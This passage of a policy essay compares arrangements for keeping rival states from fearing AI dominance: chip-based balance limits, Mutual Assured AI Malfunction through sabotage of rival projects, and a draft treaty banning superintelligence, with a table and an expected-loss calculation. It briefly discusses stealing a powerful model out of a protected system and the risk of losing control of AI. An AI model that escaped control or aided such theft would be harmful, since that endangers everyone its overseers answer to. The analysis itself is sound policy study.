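Aarne and Petrie describe "balance of power guarantees," under which no state could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, so the leading state would not have to promise restraint. Limits built into AI chips would hold back the leader. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits is similar, but people would have to apply the limits.

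Maintaining a balance requires an arrangement that covers more parties than a promise between two states. Aarne and Petrie point out that most goals of this kind require some assurance that all relevant actors are following the rules. If only the United States and China were bound, a third country could overtake them both.

The amount of tampering needed to break the rules depends on the violation. According to Aarne and Petrie, secretly training a leading model would require compromising many chips, whereas running or adjusting one in a forbidden way might take only a few. Copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take a single compromised device. The copy could then run without limits on unregistered chips, so even a balance that had held for years could be vulnerable to one successful theft.

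The leading state would give up part of its lead, but it would not have to trust a mechanism that could suddenly shut down its weapons. Patell and Guest leave open which strategy has the better trade-offs.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to restrain one another without any promise from the leading state. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project. It might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and bomb data centres if milder methods failed. Neither side would make such a bid, because each would expect the other to sabotage it.

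They argue that this threat already largely exists, because big AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on which steps count as escalation and build data centres away from cities.

A rival could instead degrade a state's AI through sabotage, acting when the state comes close to dominance rather than when it attacks. The rival does not need to trust its enemy's hardware, but it has to judge from intelligence reports how close a project is to a decisive advantage, and a commercial project might look much the same as a military one. The threat of sabotage also works only while the leading state's data centres remain vulnerable, so measures that protect them from thieves and terrorists would weaken it.

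Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building that trust. The objection is fair, although the problems with triggers and verification suggest that such trust would take a long time to build. The threat of sabotage has a more immediate drawback, because carrying it out could start the war that a commitment is supposed to prevent, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres would already be an act of preventive war.

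### An agreement not to build superintelligence

States could also agree that nobody will build superintelligence, an approach that Patell and Guest associate with Katzke and Futerman. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows what such an agreement might contain. The treaty's main purpose is to stop AI from killing everyone, whichever country builds it. If the treaty worked, it would also remove the fear that one state will use superintelligence to dominate the rest.

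The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for high-impact models. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. States would have to report runs of more than 10²² operations in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could monitor the runs and order a pause.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. A rough calculation helps explain why this limit is so low. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks, so even a legal undeclared cluster could break that rule.

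A simple majority of the agency's 15-member council could order a surprise inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, which might be as hard for Washington or Beijing to accept as the limits. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. According to the annotations, the danger from a non-member that builds superintelligence is comparable to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, and the world must treat it accordingly. The agreement could therefore lead to war with a state that stayed outside.

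No major power is close to signing such a treaty. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence in the United States, but senators did not expect the proposal to move forward (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What others must verify | What the leading state gives up | What happens if it fails |
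|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic degradation | That the mechanism works and covers every important system | Some control over its own computers or weapons | An attack goes unpunished, or a false trigger disarms the owner |
| Chips in escrow | The size of the deposit and of the stock at home | Physical control of many chips | The attacker retakes the chips or manages without them |
| Political restraint | Laws, appointments and published rules | Some secrecy and freedom of action | A later government ignores or reverses the promise |
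| Enforced balance | The chips and capabilities of every serious competitor | Part of its lead | One state pulls ahead while others are still bound |
| Threat of sabotage | How close a rival is to dominance, mostly by spying | The security of its AI projects | Sabotage comes too late or escalates into war |
| No superintelligence | That nobody anywhere exceeds the limits | The chance to build superintelligence, and most of its lead | Someone builds it in secret, or states use force to stop them |

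Sabotage is the only one of these options that a rival can adopt without the leading state's consent. The United States may therefore face the threat of sabotage whatever else it does, and a commitment could help partly by making the rival slower to carry it out.

Some of the arrangements would work well together. A register of AI chips would help to verify automatic degradation, escrow, a balance or a ban, so governments could start building the register before choosing between them. They could also begin political restraint immediately and rely on it during the years it would take to build anything more dependable. But sabotage and automatic degradation would conflict if the rival could secretly interfere with the mechanism, because the owner would have difficulty telling a false trigger from an attack.

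### If the sceptics are right

A mechanism meant to prevent war over a decisive strategic advantage is worth less if such an advantage is impossible or such a war is very unlikely. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study in which Coates concludes that the only state with powerful AI would probably not gain a decisive advantage. They place Burdette and colleagues (2025) among those who consider preventive war least likely, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who consider it most likely.

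If Coates is right and rival governments agree, they would have little reason to start a war, and the mechanism would add the risk of a false trigger with almost no benefit. If the rivals wrongly believed an advantage was possible, reassurance would still be useful, but the United States might achieve more by helping them see that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. The rivals could also make those forces harder to destroy without relying on anyone's promise.

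Doubts about the likelihood of preventive war weaken the case more directly. In the earlier game, the leader lost 5 from a preventive war and 12 from a false trigger. If the chance of war without the mechanism is 5 per cent, even a mechanism that removed the danger completely would reduce the leader's average loss by only 0.25. It would be worth having only if the chance of a false trigger over its whole life were below about 2 per cent. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1 in 100 a year, that chance is nearly 10 per cent over ten years. If the chance of war is 1 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.4 per cent.

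Under these assumptions, talks and published rules are easier to justify than automatic degradation. They cannot disable a country's computers by mistake, so they may be worthwhile even if war is improbable. The sceptics' arguments also do not weaken the main case for banning superintelligence, which concerns losing control of AI and does not depend on whether one state could dominate another.

Opinions about the danger could change quickly, however, if AI systems began to do things that the sceptics had thought impossible. Engineers could prepare by designing and testing a mechanism without installing it, so that triggering it would do no harm. This would shorten the development time, but getting the mechanism into most of the world's advanced chips would still take years.
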